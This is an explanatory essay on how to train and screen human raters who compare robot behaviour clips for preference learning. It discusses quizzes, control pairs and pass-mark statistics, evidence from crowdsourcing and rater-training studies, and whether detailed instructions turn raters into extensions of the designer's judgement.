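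Whatever the source, the practice answers need careful checking, because wrong feedback would teach all the raters the same mistake.

Rewording the question doesn't require knowing the right answers, so it would be the easiest of these methods to try on robot clips. Christiano and colleagues told raters to judge only what happens in the clip, which resembles the "immediate outcomes" question. Researchers could give that instruction to one group of raters, ask another group about decision-making, and compare their labels on the same pairs of clips.

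## Checking that raters have understood

Raters can read the instructions, watch the examples, finish the practice round and still have the goal wrong. Muslimani and Taylor's session had no step that would have revealed this. Researchers can use several kinds of checks:

| Check | What the rater does | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | Answers questions about the task | Facts the rater never took in | Whether the rater uses those facts when comparing clips |
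| Control pairs | Compares clips with an obvious answer | Inattention, or a goal read backwards | Confusion about awkward pairs |
| Expert-labelled pairs | Compares ordinary clips that an expert has already labelled | Wrong use of the comparison rules | Mistakes the expert also makes |
| Repeated pairs | Compares the same clips twice | Slips, fatigue and shifting criteria | A misunderstanding that never changes |
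| Restating the task | Explains it in their own words | What exactly the rater believes | Inattention later on |

### A quiz and a control pair

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used both a quiz and a control pair in their delivery game. The quiz came after the 50 labels and had six questions, such as what happens when the van runs into a sheep. A fully correct answer earned one point and a partly correct one half a point. They discarded all the labels of anyone who scored below 3.5 out of 6. They chose this pass mark from a histogram of the scores, trying to keep standards high without losing too much data.

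A rater can pass on total score despite a serious misunderstanding. Someone who thinks the van earns points for hitting sheep, but gets the other five questions right, scores 5 and passes. The control pair, which was the last of the 50, can catch this person. It always showed one path that ended in a sheep, the worst possible outcome, and one that didn't. The researchers discarded the labels of anyone who chose the sheep path in this pair or in any other that offered the same choice.

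*Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, which used similar checks, reports how many participants failed each one. Of 143 participants, 58 scored below the quiz's pass mark of 4.5 out of 7. Of the 85 who passed, 35 (41%) had preferred a sheep collision at least once, so only 50 people's labels remained. All 143 had approval ratings of at least 99% on the crowdsourcing platform they came from, so a high rating did not guarantee that a participant would pass the checks.

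Many of those 35 people probably knew that sheep were bad but didn't apply the rule or weren't paying attention. Excluding people for a single lapse is strict, though, because a careful rater who slips on 2% of such pairs has an 18% chance of slipping at least once in ten.

### Why the exclusion figures don't show that training helped

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed 19 of 49 people from their training experiment and 33 of 60 from the experiment that only reworded the question.

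| Experiment | Group | Took part | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Control | 19 | 9 (47%) |
| | Partial return | 19 | 9 (47%) |
| | Regret | 11 | 1 (9%) |
| Rewording the question | Control | 20 | 11 (55%) |
| | Partial return | 18 | 9 (50%) |
| | Regret | 22 | 13 (59%) |

These results don't clearly show that training improves comprehension. Only one of the 11 people who learned the regret rule failed, but the partial-return group had similar training and as many of them failed as in the control group. Regret training in particular could still have helped, because participants had to plan routes across the map and so needed to know what every object did.

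The groups are too small to settle this. A chi-squared test across the three training groups gives a p-value of about 0.07. Comparing only the regret and control groups gives about 0.05, but that overstates the evidence, because one would single out the regret group only after seeing the results. Some people may also have found the regret exercises too hard and quit before the quiz, leaving a more able group to take it. The quiz asked about the rules of the game, so even a perfect score would not show that someone understood regret.

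Exclusions on this scale also make recruitment harder. In the rewording experiment, the researchers needed a tenth person who passed the checks for the regret group, but could not find one before the pool of available participants might have changed, so they used nine people in every group.

### Asking before labelling starts

*Cross-Centaur* (2026), a study of decision-making in psychological tasks, put two comprehension and attention questions between the instructions and each task. Researchers who do the same with robot clips can correct misunderstandings before any labels count. If they wait until after labelling to quiz raters, they can only use the answers to decide which labels to discard.

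The same study also checked for inattention during the tasks. It excluded a person's data from a task if their median response time was below 200 milliseconds or they left the browser window more than five times, but kept their data from other tasks. Excluding data task by task would also suit raters who label several robot tasks, since someone may understand the walking task but misread the instructions for a robot arm.

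Raters can also restate the task in their own words. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027) used a related exercise. Participants taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate, taking turns with a simulated teacher whose lessons they could not see. In two parts of the study, the robot began each of the participant's rounds by showing a pair of arrangements that indicated what it had already learned. Participants had to complete the sentence "The robot believes ..." before continuing.

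The exercise had no pass mark, and participants could answer "not sure". Its purpose was to make them think about what the robot had shown them. Mirenzi and Admoni excluded only 5 of the 106 people who finished, all for taking more than 100 minutes.

A researcher could ask raters of robot clips, "Which clip is better if neither pole balances?" If someone writes "the one where the pole moves more", the researcher can see that this rater would reward a spinning pole. A multiple-choice quiz reveals that mistake only if its writer anticipated it. But someone has to read the written answers, which takes time when there are a hundred raters.

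### How to set a pass mark

Suppose a researcher mixes ten control pairs into the work and requires eight right answers. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, then:

P(pass) = 45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

The three terms are the probabilities of exactly eight, nine and ten right answers. For a rater who guesses between left and right, p is 0.5 and the total is 56/1,024, or 5.5%. The table also covers pass marks of seven and nine.

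| Accuracy on control pairs | Passes if 7 needed | Passes if 8 needed | Passes if 9 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 17.2% | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| 80% | 87.9% | 67.8% | 37.6% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 98.8% | 91.4% |

A pass mark of eight excludes most guessers and almost no careful raters, but also about a third of raters who are right 80% of the time. Excluding that third may be reasonable, because someone who gets a fifth of the obvious pairs wrong will probably do worse on close ones. Raising the mark to nine excludes a few more guessers, but also about one in 12 of the best raters.

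The formula works for random slips but not for misunderstandings. A cart-pole rater who likes spinning poles will get every control pair with a spinning pole wrong and may get all the others right. If only two of the ten pairs show a spinning pole, this rater can score eight and pass every time. It is therefore better to include at least one control pair for each rule that raters might misread, and to check which pairs they got wrong as well as how many.

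Raters can also pass without understanding the task if the right answers follow a pattern. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), people judged how harmful AI-generated images were, and five completely harmless images served as attention checks. Someone who marked everything as harmless would have passed all five, so the researchers also flagged anyone who chose that answer more than 35 times. With robot clips, the better clip should appear on the left in half of the control pairs, so that someone who always presses left gets only half of them right and fails.

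### Expert-labelled pairs and the *Uni-RLHF* filters

Control pairs are deliberately easy, so they can't show whether raters apply the comparison rules to ordinary clips. *Uni-RLHF* used expert labels for this. Its filters worked in two ways:

- **Discarding labels.** The researchers mixed a small set of expert-labelled data into the crowd's work and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold. They do not give the threshold. A single label is simply right or wrong, so the threshold presumably applied to a batch of labels or to everything from one worker.
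- **Rewriting the instructions.** They also checked labels while the work was going on, summarised the common problems and improved the task description.

Researchers can discard the labels of raters who misunderstood the description, but rewriting it can stop others from making the same mistake. If nearly everyone misreads a sentence, discarding their labels would leave almost none, but a clearer sentence could fix the problem. The researchers would still need to recheck labels collected before the change, since those may be based on the misreading.

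These filters helped the crowd reach 98% agreement with experts, but expert labels are a less certain standard for ordinary pairs than for obvious ones. For *R2S-Eval* (2026), three people compared 200 pairs of robot videos in each of two settings, using the same criteria, such as smooth movement and task completion. All three agreed on only 78.5% of pairs in one setting and 80% in the other. If a researcher made a test from ten such pairs, chosen at random and labelled by one expert, careful people would disagree on about two of them. A rater who differed from the expert on those two and made a mistake on one other pair would score seven and fail if the pass mark were eight.

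### Repeated pairs

Repeated pairs can check a rater's consistency without an expert, because the rater's second answer is compared with their first. Lyu and colleagues used ten repeated pairs per person and excluded nobody for inconsistency.

Repeating ten pairs is enough to compare two groups but not to judge one person. In the group that used the plain interface, people gave the same answer 79% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between people. If everyone had been equally consistent, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 13 points. So a cutoff based on these ten pairs would mostly have removed people whose scores were low by chance.

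*Generative Action Tell-Tales* (2025) excluded people for inconsistency. Participants rated AI-generated videos of human movement, and 5 of the 30 videos each person saw were duplicates. Of 246 participants, 207 rated the duplicates consistently enough to pass. The researchers then removed 14 more whose scores too often fell far from the group's average, along with anyone who had rated fewer than ten videos. A final cutoff, which they chose to balance reliability against the number of people kept, left 121 raters for one question and 141 for the other.

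Repeating a pair of videos with the sides swapped can reveal a rater who always presses left, because that rater will choose a different video each time. If the sides stay the same, the rater's answers will match and seem consistent. *StrideWorld* (2026), which had people compare AI-generated videos of routes through a scene, repeated six clear-cut pairs this way, with the sides swapped.

The same study asked raters to judge whether the scene kept its shape and to ignore image quality, then tested whether their choices followed image quality anyway. A similar check for robot clips could test, for example, whether raters who should ignore speed still tend to choose the faster robot. This would also reveal an error that all the raters share, which repeated pairs cannot do. The study's researchers fixed their analysis before collecting any answers, so they could not adjust it to suit the results.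 Researchers who choose a pass mark from a histogram of scores can still adjust it in this way.

### Selecting people or teaching them

Excluding raters who fail a check can raise measured accuracy even if no rater improves. Suppose 60 of 100 raters are right 95% of the time and 40 are right 60% of the time, so their average accuracy is 81%. If they are as accurate on control pairs as on the rest, a test of ten control pairs with a pass mark of eight would pass about 59 of the better raters and 7 of the weaker ones. The average accuracy of the remaining raters would be 91%.

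More accurate labels help a robot whether they come from selecting raters or teaching them. The difference matters when researchers want to know whether their preparation of raters works. If they report accuracy only for people who passed the check, poor instructions with a strict filter can look better than good instructions with no filter.

Exclusion can also distort a comparison between two kinds of preparation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed nearly half of their control group but only one person from the regret group. If people who fail the checks also tend to follow regret less closely, excluding them improved the control group's results more, so the measured effect of regret training is too small. Researchers can avoid this by also reporting results for everyone they assigned to each group. That requires keeping the excluded data, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues lost for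 another experiment through a data management error.

Excluding raters may also remove people who understood the task but disagree with the researcher. A filter based on the reward function would have penalised the volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* for rejecting clumsy movement. Removing people whose scores are far from the average carries a similar risk, since an unusual opinion can look like carelessness.

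One answer to both objections is to retrain raters who fail, by explaining their mistakes and repeating the relevant example, and then test them on new control pairs. This keeps people who were only confused, but it also gives those who haven't learned anything another chance to pass. With ten pairs and a pass mark of eight, a second test raises a guesser's chance of passing from 5.5% to 10.6%. A rater who is right 80% of the time and fails the first test has a 68% chance of passing the second even without retraining. To tell whether retraining helped, a researcher would have to retest some of the raters who failed without retraining them first, and compare the results.

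Researchers can avoid excluding raters for legitimate disagreement by counting only errors on pairs with an undisputed answer. To find such pairs, they could show candidate pairs to several people who know the task and keep only the pairs on which everyone independently agrees, such as one where one robot walks steadily and the other falls at once. *Whose View of Safety?* similarly used only completely harmless images as attention checks, and reviewed flagged raters by hand.

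Pairs this obvious will not reveal subtler misunderstandings about, for example, how to rank two failures. Expert-labelled pairs can, but when a rater disagrees with the expert's label, it is better to talk to the rater than to exclude them. They may have misread a rule or noticed something the expert missed.

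## Evidence from other rating and teaching tasks

Outside robotics, researchers have compared ways of preparing raters using larger groups than the ten people per group in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments. None of their tasks involved pairs of robot clips, and the differences limit how far the results apply:

| Task | One item | Source of the right answer | Format | Delay before the test |
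|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | A question that takes 7 to 10 minutes | A fact that anyone can check | Single | None |
| Labelling photos, tweets and word lists | One photo, tweet or list | A known answer or expert labels | Single | None |
| Finding facts in news text | One sentence | Official guidelines | Single | None |
| Outlining surgical instruments | One video frame | Expert outlines | Single | None |
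| Rating people at work | A filmed meeting of about 15 minutes | Agreement among trained raters | Single | None, or one day |
| Comparing robot clips | Two clips of a few seconds | A reward function, an expert or the rater's own view | Pair | Often several rounds of labelling |

### Crowd work: examples, practice and tests

In *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) taught crowd workers to answer questions that need several web searches. They assigned 1,872 people in turn to five groups. The control group got only instructions, while the other four first did two training tasks. Everyone then got the same five test questions.

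| Training | Correct answers | Total time | Pay for training | Finished everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 41 minutes | $0 | 38% |
| Answering two extra questions | 55% | 55 minutes | $2.43 | 19% |
| Answering two questions, then seeing an expert's solution to each | 52% | 55 minutes | $2.44 | 19% |
| Reading two expert solutions | 61% | 50 minutes | $0.20 | 39% |
| Reviewing two other workers' solutions | 56% | 57 minutes | $1.00 | 29% |

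The accuracy and time figures cover only people who finished. Among them, only the group that read expert solutions was significantly more accurate than the control group, by 0.42 standard deviations. Reading the two solutions seems to have taken about two minutes. The group spent most of its extra time on the test questions, where members worked more slowly and wrote longer accounts of their searches.

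Dropout could have distorted these comparisons, because people who find the task hard may be more likely to quit. The fairest comparison is between the control group and the group that read expert solutions, which lost almost the same share of people. The two groups that practised lost four in five people, and even those who stayed did worse than the group that read expert solutions.

Practice followed by an expert's solution helped surprisingly little. It did reduce one mistake, answering only part of the question, which accounted for 16% of this group's wrong answers on one test question, compared with 39% of the control group's. But on a question where Doroudi and colleagues had found no common mistake of this kind, only 26% of the group answered correctly, compared with 43% of the control group. Doroudi and colleagues suspect that people looked for what they had got wrong and skipped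 the rest of the solution.

People rating robot behavior might do the same in a practice round. Someone who wrongly picks a spinning pole may learn to avoid spinning poles without reading the other rules. A researcher could reduce this risk by including a practice pair for each rule and showing some explained examples first. Doroudi and colleagues also suggest asking people how the expert's approach differed from their own, though they did not test this.

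In a second experiment with 954 people, Doroudi and colleagues tested whether other workers' solutions could replace expert examples. One group read expert solutions, another reviewed randomly chosen solutions by other workers, and a third reviewed a short solution followed by a long one. The three groups did about equally well, with 58% to 60% correct. The paper's abstract says that reviewing other workers' solutions can beat expert examples, but this claim rests on 34 people in the third group who happened to review a medium-length solution and then a very long one, and who got 74% right. Doroudi and colleagues picked out this subgroup after the experiment, so the result needs a new test.

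In the first experiment, it made no clear difference whether the reviewed solution had reached the right answer. I would not expect the same for robot clips, because a rater who copies a wrong comparison rule from someone else can apply it to every pair. A wrong answer to one search question does little harm because it can't be reused on the next question.

People who rate robot clips may also learn less from examples. An expert's search solution shows a chain of steps that a beginner might never think of, whereas a rater of two-second clips mainly needs to know what to look at and which rule comes first. But robot clips resemble one another much more than search questions do, so raters should find it easier to apply what they learned from an example.

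In *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data*, Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert (2015) compared training with screening and extra pay. Workers estimated the number of people in photos, rated the mood of tweets or found the word that didn't belong in a list. Each combination of task and preparation had 40 workers, who labelled 50 items each. Some workers had to pass a reading test, some studied examples and rules for the task and then had to label eight out of ten items correctly, and some did both. Half of the groups could also double their pay by matching the majority's answers.

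Screening and training both improved the labels, while the bonus made little difference except in the simplest condition. But everyone in the training groups had passed the eight-out-of-ten test, so the results don't separate the effect of the training from the effect of removing weaker workers.

The overall effect was also smaller than the reported p-values (below 10⁻¹⁵) might suggest. Cramér's V measures how strongly two things are related, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. For right and wrong answers across several groups, it is:

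V = √(χ² / N)

Here χ² is the chi-squared statistic and N is the number of labels. With 59,375 labels, V is 0.08 when "right" means matching the crowd (χ² = 388.86) and 0.05 when it means matching an expert (χ² = 149.12). Particular pairs of groups can differ by more than this. The p-values are tiny partly because the test treats each person's 50 labels as independent.

The type of preparation and pay therefore affected agreement with the crowd more than agreement with experts. In a second experiment, Mitra and colleagues had workers judge the credibility of tweets, and compared three kinds of bonus and a method in which workers chose between earlier answers. The bonus for matching the majority produced the most agreement with the crowd, but the four methods did not differ significantly in agreement with the three librarians who served as experts. Paying people who rate robot behavior to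 agree with one another could likewise make their labels more consistent without making them more accurate.

Mitra and colleagues conclude that screening and training work better than elaborate incentive schemes. Their second experiment can't test this, because every worker in it had been screened and trained.

*Effective Crowd Annotation for Relation Extraction* (Liu, Soderland and colleagues, 2016) used a stricter procedure called Gated Instruction, in which workers had to pass tests. Workers read news sentences and marked facts about people, such as where someone was born or lived. They were told to mark only what the sentence stated. If it said that someone worked in a city, they were not to assume that the person lived there. Christiano and colleagues similarly told raters to judge only what a clip shows.

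1. **Tutorial.** Workers learned the definition of each kind of fact and labelled practice sentences. They got immediate feedback with an explanation, and could not continue until they had corrected every mistake.
2. **Entry test.** They answered five questions with known answers and got feedback on their mistakes. Anyone who failed most of the questions had to leave.
3. **Continued checks.** They then worked through up to ten batches of 20 questions. Batches 2, 4 and 8 each contained five hidden test questions. Workers had to get at least 80% of the last ten test questions right to continue.

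Liu and colleagues chose test questions that people tend to get wrong if they have misunderstood the guidelines. Robot researchers could choose control pairs the same way.

Another team had already collected crowd labels for the same sentences, using less training and weaker checks. Liu and colleagues compared the two sets on a sample of 200. Precision (the share of marked facts that were correct) was 0.50 in the older set and 0.77 with Gated Instruction. Recall (the share of correct facts that workers found) was 0.70 in the older set and 0.78 with Gated Instruction. The comparison was not randomised, and the two teams used different workers and websites. Even if Gated Instruction caused the whole improvement, the tutorial and the exclusion of weak workers could both have contributed.

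Liu and colleagues also tested whether better labels produced a better program. They measured each program's performance by its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. A program trained only on automatically generated labels scored 0.40. Adding the older crowd labels for 10,000 sentences raised this to 0.43, and adding the new labels for the same sentences instead raised it to 0.47.

The better labels also changed the best way to spend a fixed budget. Liu and colleagues got a better program by collecting one label for each of many sentences than by taking a majority vote of three or more workers on fewer sentences. If people rating robot behavior are equally well prepared, researchers may do better to show them new pairs than to have several people label each pair. They would still need more than one person to label some pairs, to find rules that people interpret differently.

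A robot researcher can copy this procedure only where the rules settle the answer, and not for choices that are a matter of taste.

There is also some evidence on how long such gains last. In Liu and colleagues' experience, workers who started out accurate stayed accurate for the whole session. Doroudi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people given tips on web searching were still faster at similar searches a week later. People who return to rate a robot after a week may remember the early rules, but those rules may no longer decide most pairs because the robot will have improved.

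### Medical images: longer text or pictures

A large study of surgical video gives more direct evidence on whether to add more text or more examples to instructions. In it, 864 people from four annotation companies and the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk outlined instruments in 234 frames from keyhole operations. Each person saw one of three versions of the instructions. The researchers counted it as a severe error when someone missed an instrument completely.

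| Instructions | Length | Typical change in severe errors |
|---|---|---|
| Short text | 7 slides, 168 words | — |
| Longer text | 10 slides, 446 words | 0.4% more than with the short text |
| Longer text with pictures | 16 slides, 961 words | 33.9% fewer than with the longer text |

(The changes are medians across the five suppliers.)

The longer text added detail, counterexamples and unusual cases but did not improve the outlines. In a separate survey, professional annotators had said that thorough descriptions would help them. Asking raters which instructions they would like therefore cannot replace testing the instructions.

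With pictures, the odds of a severe error were 0.37 times the odds with the short text. Someone who would otherwise make such an error 20% of the time would make one about 8.5% of the time. Most of the improvement came on difficult frames, such as those with poor lighting or crossed instruments. When people found the instrument, the pictures did not make their outlines significantly more precise.

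The pictures may not explain all of the improvement, because the version with pictures had more than twice as many words as the longer text. The researchers also tested the versions one after another, at least ten days apart and with new people each time, instead of assigning people to versions at random.

The result still fits the improvement that *Uni-RLHF* found when crowd workers saw labelled examples. It also suggests that example clips are most likely to prevent raters from overlooking events, such as a can bumping the table. They may help less when a rater sees both clips clearly but can't decide which walk is smoother.

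People who outline an instrument in a still frame can look at it for as long as they like. A bump in a robot clip may last a fraction of a second, so raters need to know when to look as well as what to look for. They can learn when to look from a clip that they can replay or slow down, but not from a still picture.

### Judging people's performance

Managers who rate employees often have different ideas of what good work looks like. Frame-of-reference training is meant to give them the same standard. A trainer defines each quality to be rated, such as leadership, and describes good, average and poor behaviour. The raters then score a recorded performance, compare their scores with those of experts and discuss the reasons for any differences.

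Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 review, *Rater training for performance appraisal*, covered frame-of-reference training and three other methods: warning raters about common errors, teaching them the qualities to rate, and training them to observe behaviour. Roch, Woehr and colleagues updated the review in *Rater training revisited* (2012), with over four times as many studies. They found that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy, though some kinds more than others.

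Borman's differential accuracy was among the measures that improved most. It measures how closely a rater's scores for different people on the same quality follow the experts' scores. Of the usual accuracy measures, it is probably the most relevant to robot clips, because a comparison depends only on which performance is better. A rater who scores everyone one point too high on a five-point scale would still answer every comparison correctly.

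Some of the benefit of training could disappear when raters compare pairs. In pooled data from 471 students at three US universities, some students had 45 minutes of frame-of-reference training and the rest watched a general video about assessing performance. Both groups gave similar scores to a manager who handled a meeting well. The untrained group was too generous to a manager who handled one badly, but on average still scored that manager lower than the good one. If the students had only been asked which manager did better, the two groups' answers would probably have been much more alike. Training might have mattered more for a choice between two bad meetings, but the students saw only one good meeting and one bad one.

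For *The Effects of Rater Training and Practice and Feedback* (1995), Cesare and Dickinson randomly assigned 99 students to one of three kinds of training and to zero, one or three practice trials. The next day, the students watched and rated seven filmed role plays.

| Training | What it involved | Time without practice trials |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | How to use the rating forms | 30 minutes |
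| Frame-of-reference training | Standards, examples and discussion | 3 hours 30 minutes |
| Cognitive modelling | The same, plus an expert who thought aloud while rating | About 4 hours |

Each practice trial added 30 to 45 minutes. Frame-of-reference training produced the most accurate ratings, but extra practice did not improve accuracy. In his dissertation on the same experiment, *Accuracy of Performance Measurement* (1989), Cesare reports that students who had heard the expert think aloud missed fewer of the behaviours on a checklist but were just as likely to report behaviours that had not occurred.

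The experiment doesn't show that practice is useless. Even the trained students with no practice trials had watched a demonstration video and heard how experts scored it, so the experiment tested practice beyond that first example. The students with basic instructions got no feedback on their practice, so only 22 people got feedback for each number of trials. Comparing two groups of that size would detect a benefit of half a standard deviation less than half the time.

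McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, found almost the opposite. They compared each part of the training with a more carefully designed control group. Repeated practice improved accuracy, and feedback increased the benefit. The lessons on standards made raters agree more with one another, but did not make them more accurate than the control group. The results may conflict because Cesare and Dickinson's control group had so little preparation that almost any lesson would have seemed effective by comparison. A robot researcher who wants to test a practice round should therefore give the control group the same clips and the same amount of time, and leave out only the feedback.

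Warning raters about common mistakes can backfire. In *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, Pulakos (1983) randomly assigned 108 people to training in how to rate accurately, training in how to avoid typical rating errors, both, or no training. The accuracy training made ratings more accurate. The error training reduced the halo effect, in which one good quality raises all of a person's scores, but did not improve accuracy. People who got both were less accurate than those who got only the accuracy training.

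One possible explanation is that people who have heard about the halo effect start to vary their scores even when someone really is good at everything. Similarly, someone rating robots who is warned not to favour fast ones might begin to favour slow ones. It is probably safer to tell raters when speed should count, for example only if both robots stay upright.

**Faster ways to teach the standard.** Three and a half hours of training would be excessive for most robot studies, given that Muslimani and Taylor's whole session took at most an hour and a half. Much of that time also goes on skills that robot raters hardly need, because they can rewatch a two-second clip, while someone watching a 15-minute meeting has to notice dozens of behaviours, sort them into categories and remember them until the end.

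Hoffman, Gorman and colleagues (2012), in *Evidence for the Effectiveness of an Alternative Multisource Performance Rating Methodology*, put the rating standards on the form. Raters who used this form were about as accurate as those who had frame-of-reference training, and more accurate than a control group. A robotics researcher can similarly keep the comparison rules on the screen next to the clips. Metcalf and colleagues' crowd workers had a description of success above each pair, but it left out some rules they needed.

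The training should also match the question that raters will answer later. *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* describes an experiment that combined different kinds of training with different rating forms, and training worked best when it matched the form. This is a good reason for people who will compare robot clips to practise on pairs, even though single clips are easier to find and explain. Someone who has learned to score clips from 1 to 5 may give two failures the same low score and call them equal.

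Adding raters is another way to improve accuracy. Wirz, Melchers and colleagues used ratings from a simulated job selection to compare how training, professional background and the number of raters per team affected accuracy. Training had the strongest effect. A similar pattern is likely in robot studies only if raters share most of their labelling errors.

All of these experiments needed experts to agree on the right scores, and agreement is harder to reach about a manager's leadership or a robot's gait than about a fact on the web.

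### Teaching robots by demonstration

People who teach a robot by demonstration also need preparation, but they need different skills. In *How Should We Teach Robots*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to teach a robot arm three tasks: moving a peg, touching a point with a probe and wrapping a cable. Each person taught every task in three ways, by moving the arm by hand, by using a joystick and by making hand gestures. The robot then repeated each of the 168 demonstrations, usually at least three times.

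| Task | By hand | Joystick | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the peg | 88% | 99% | 93% |
| Using the probe | 83% | 80% | 72% |
| Wrapping the cable | 58% | 53% | 49% |

The table shows how often the robot succeeded. The study compares ways of controlling a robot, and everyone had the same preparation, so it can't show which preparation works best. When beginners taught the robot, most failures came from poor control, such as a loose grip or a badly aligned probe, and few came from misunderstanding the goal. Practice with the controls should help demonstrators a lot. People who rate robots only have to press a key, so they need little practice with the controls and have more to gain from learning how to judge.

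Vanc and colleagues noticed that when people repeated a demonstration, the later attempt was usually more direct and reliable. However, participants repeated only about five of 168 demonstrations (3%).

Before teaching the robot, participants did the tasks themselves with one hand, because the robot has only one arm. This part of the preparation might be useful for raters too. In a minute or two, a rater would learn, for example, how hard it is to wrap a cable without a second hand to hold it, and might then be less likely to mistake a necessary pause for clumsiness. Researchers could test this by letting half of the raters try the task first and comparing how the two halves label clips with such pauses.

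## Teaching the task or dictating the answer

Every comparison rule, example and practice answer moves a decision from the raters to the researcher. If the five-step list of rules for the cart-pole settled every pair, raters would only report what they saw, such as which pole spun and which got higher. Their labels would agree very well, but they would record only the researcher's view of good balancing. Some projects need labels like these, but in others they would defeat the purpose of the work.

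*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three jobs that raters of language models may be doing. In the extension model, they apply the designer's judgement to cases the designer has no time for. In the evidence model, they inform the designer about the facts or about what a community thinks. In the authority model, their answers count because of who they are, much as a legislature's votes do. The robot examples in this table are invented, but the last two columns follow Coyne.

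| Rater's job | Robot example | Designer's answer key as a check? | Agreement between raters as a check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Balancing a pole on a cart | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence about facts | Nurses judge which way of lifting a patient is safer | No | Yes |
| Evidence about people's views | Pedestrians say how they feel about delivery robots | No | No |
| Authority | Residents decide how robots may move through their building | No | No |

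### When the goal belongs to the designer

The argument for heavy instruction is simple under the extension model. Muslimani and Taylor already knew what a balanced pole looks like and needed the 16 people to apply that idea to clips, so a label that followed their rules was correct. Under this model, Coyne sees no reason to keep a label the designer disagrees with.

Coyne's clearest example is InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model. Its researchers wrote the raters' instructions, answered questions about borderline cases in a chat room and said openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Agreeing with the researchers less than 75% of the time counted against applicants for the rating job.

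In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call this approach prescriptive because the guidelines state one belief and raters apply it. In a descriptive approach, raters give their own beliefs. Disagreement between raters is useful under prescriptive guidelines because it means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap. Prescriptive guidelines also put the designer's belief in writing, where other people can read it and object.

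To compare the approaches, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20. All three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
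| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

(Kappa is low in the first two groups because chance alone would have produced about two-thirds agreement.)

People who got the short definition disagreed as much as people who gave their personal feelings, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Those given the definition probably fell back on their own views. The experiment measured agreement, not accuracy, but the detailed guidelines clearly changed how people rated the posts.

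A robotics researcher who gives raters a one-line goal may get the same result as the short definition produced. The raters don't reliably apply the designer's standard, and their labels don't make a good survey either, because nobody asked the raters for their own views or chose them to represent anyone. Röttger and colleagues call this an undesirable middle ground. The students who labelled backflips knowing only the name of the trick may have produced labels of this kind.

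### When the raters have something to add

Heavy instruction does harm when the raters know something the designer doesn't. Suppose experienced nurses compare clips of a robot lifting a patient. If the instructions say the faster lift wins as long as the patient stays in the sling, the nurses can't use what they know about sore shoulders and fragile skin. The designer gets consistent labels that don't reflect that knowledge.

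Even informal help can influence raters' answers. In a 2022 project at Anthropic, researchers let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne still criticises the project's chat channel for hard cases because it mixed the designers' judgements into the workers' answers. A researcher who sits in the room and answers questions, as in Muslimani and Taylor's study, is useful if raters are meant to extend the designer's view, but can contaminate the evidence if they are meant to judge independently.

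Under the authority model, designers must do more than leave raters alone. The raters have to be a random or representative group, and the designers probably have to agree to be bound by their answers. Coyne doesn't think that being hired to label a system's outputs is enough to give someone authority over it. The owner of a household robot seems to have a more direct claim to authority, since the robot works in their home, but Coyne's argument is about language models and doesn't cover this case.

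Coyne argues that authority and extension can't be combined. Choosing raters who agree with the designer, calibrating them with worked examples and overruling them when they deviate all suppress the independence that gives their answers weight. These practices closely resemble expert-labelled test pairs, example videos and label filters. If residents are supposed to decide how robots move through their building, these tools do more damage the more closely they make residents' answers match the designer's.

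A majority vote can also erase disagreement that the researcher set out to measure. Suppose 60 of 100 pedestrians prefer clip A, in which the robot keeps its distance, and 40 prefer the quicker clip B. A majority label sets y(A) to 1 and y(B) to 0, as if everyone had agreed. For a survey of people's views, Coyne recommends keeping the proportions. The usual loss function can use them directly as labels, with y(A) = 0.6 and y(B) = 0.4. For that pair alone, the loss is then smallest when A's partial return is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher than B's. With the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows.

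In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) make a similar criticism of language model training. Developers present human feedback as a way to learn people's varied preferences, but they tell raters in advance how to interpret "good" behaviour, then filter out or merge their disagreements. D'Alonzo and colleagues describe the result as a mixture of survey research and content moderation. It falls short of established survey standards on what the questions measure and which population the raters represent, and outsiders can hardly scrutinise its moderation rules.

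Their evidence is a critical reading of OpenAI's public documents since 2017, so it doesn't show how much the instructions changed anyone's answers. But the complaint applies to robot studies too. If a researcher tells raters which gait to prefer and then reports that "humans preferred this gait", readers will credit the raters with the researcher's choice. Coyne calls this misattribution and warns that it can make designers look less responsible for harm than they are. Publishing the full instructions would largely fix this and would take almost no effort.

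### Following a rule without agreeing with it

Raters can follow a rule that they only partly agree with. After their training experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked both taught groups how often they agreed that their rule always picked the better path, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The 10 people who had learned partial return averaged 4.2, and the 10 who had learned regret averaged 6.3. A t-test on the reported averages and variances gives a p-value of about 0.002.

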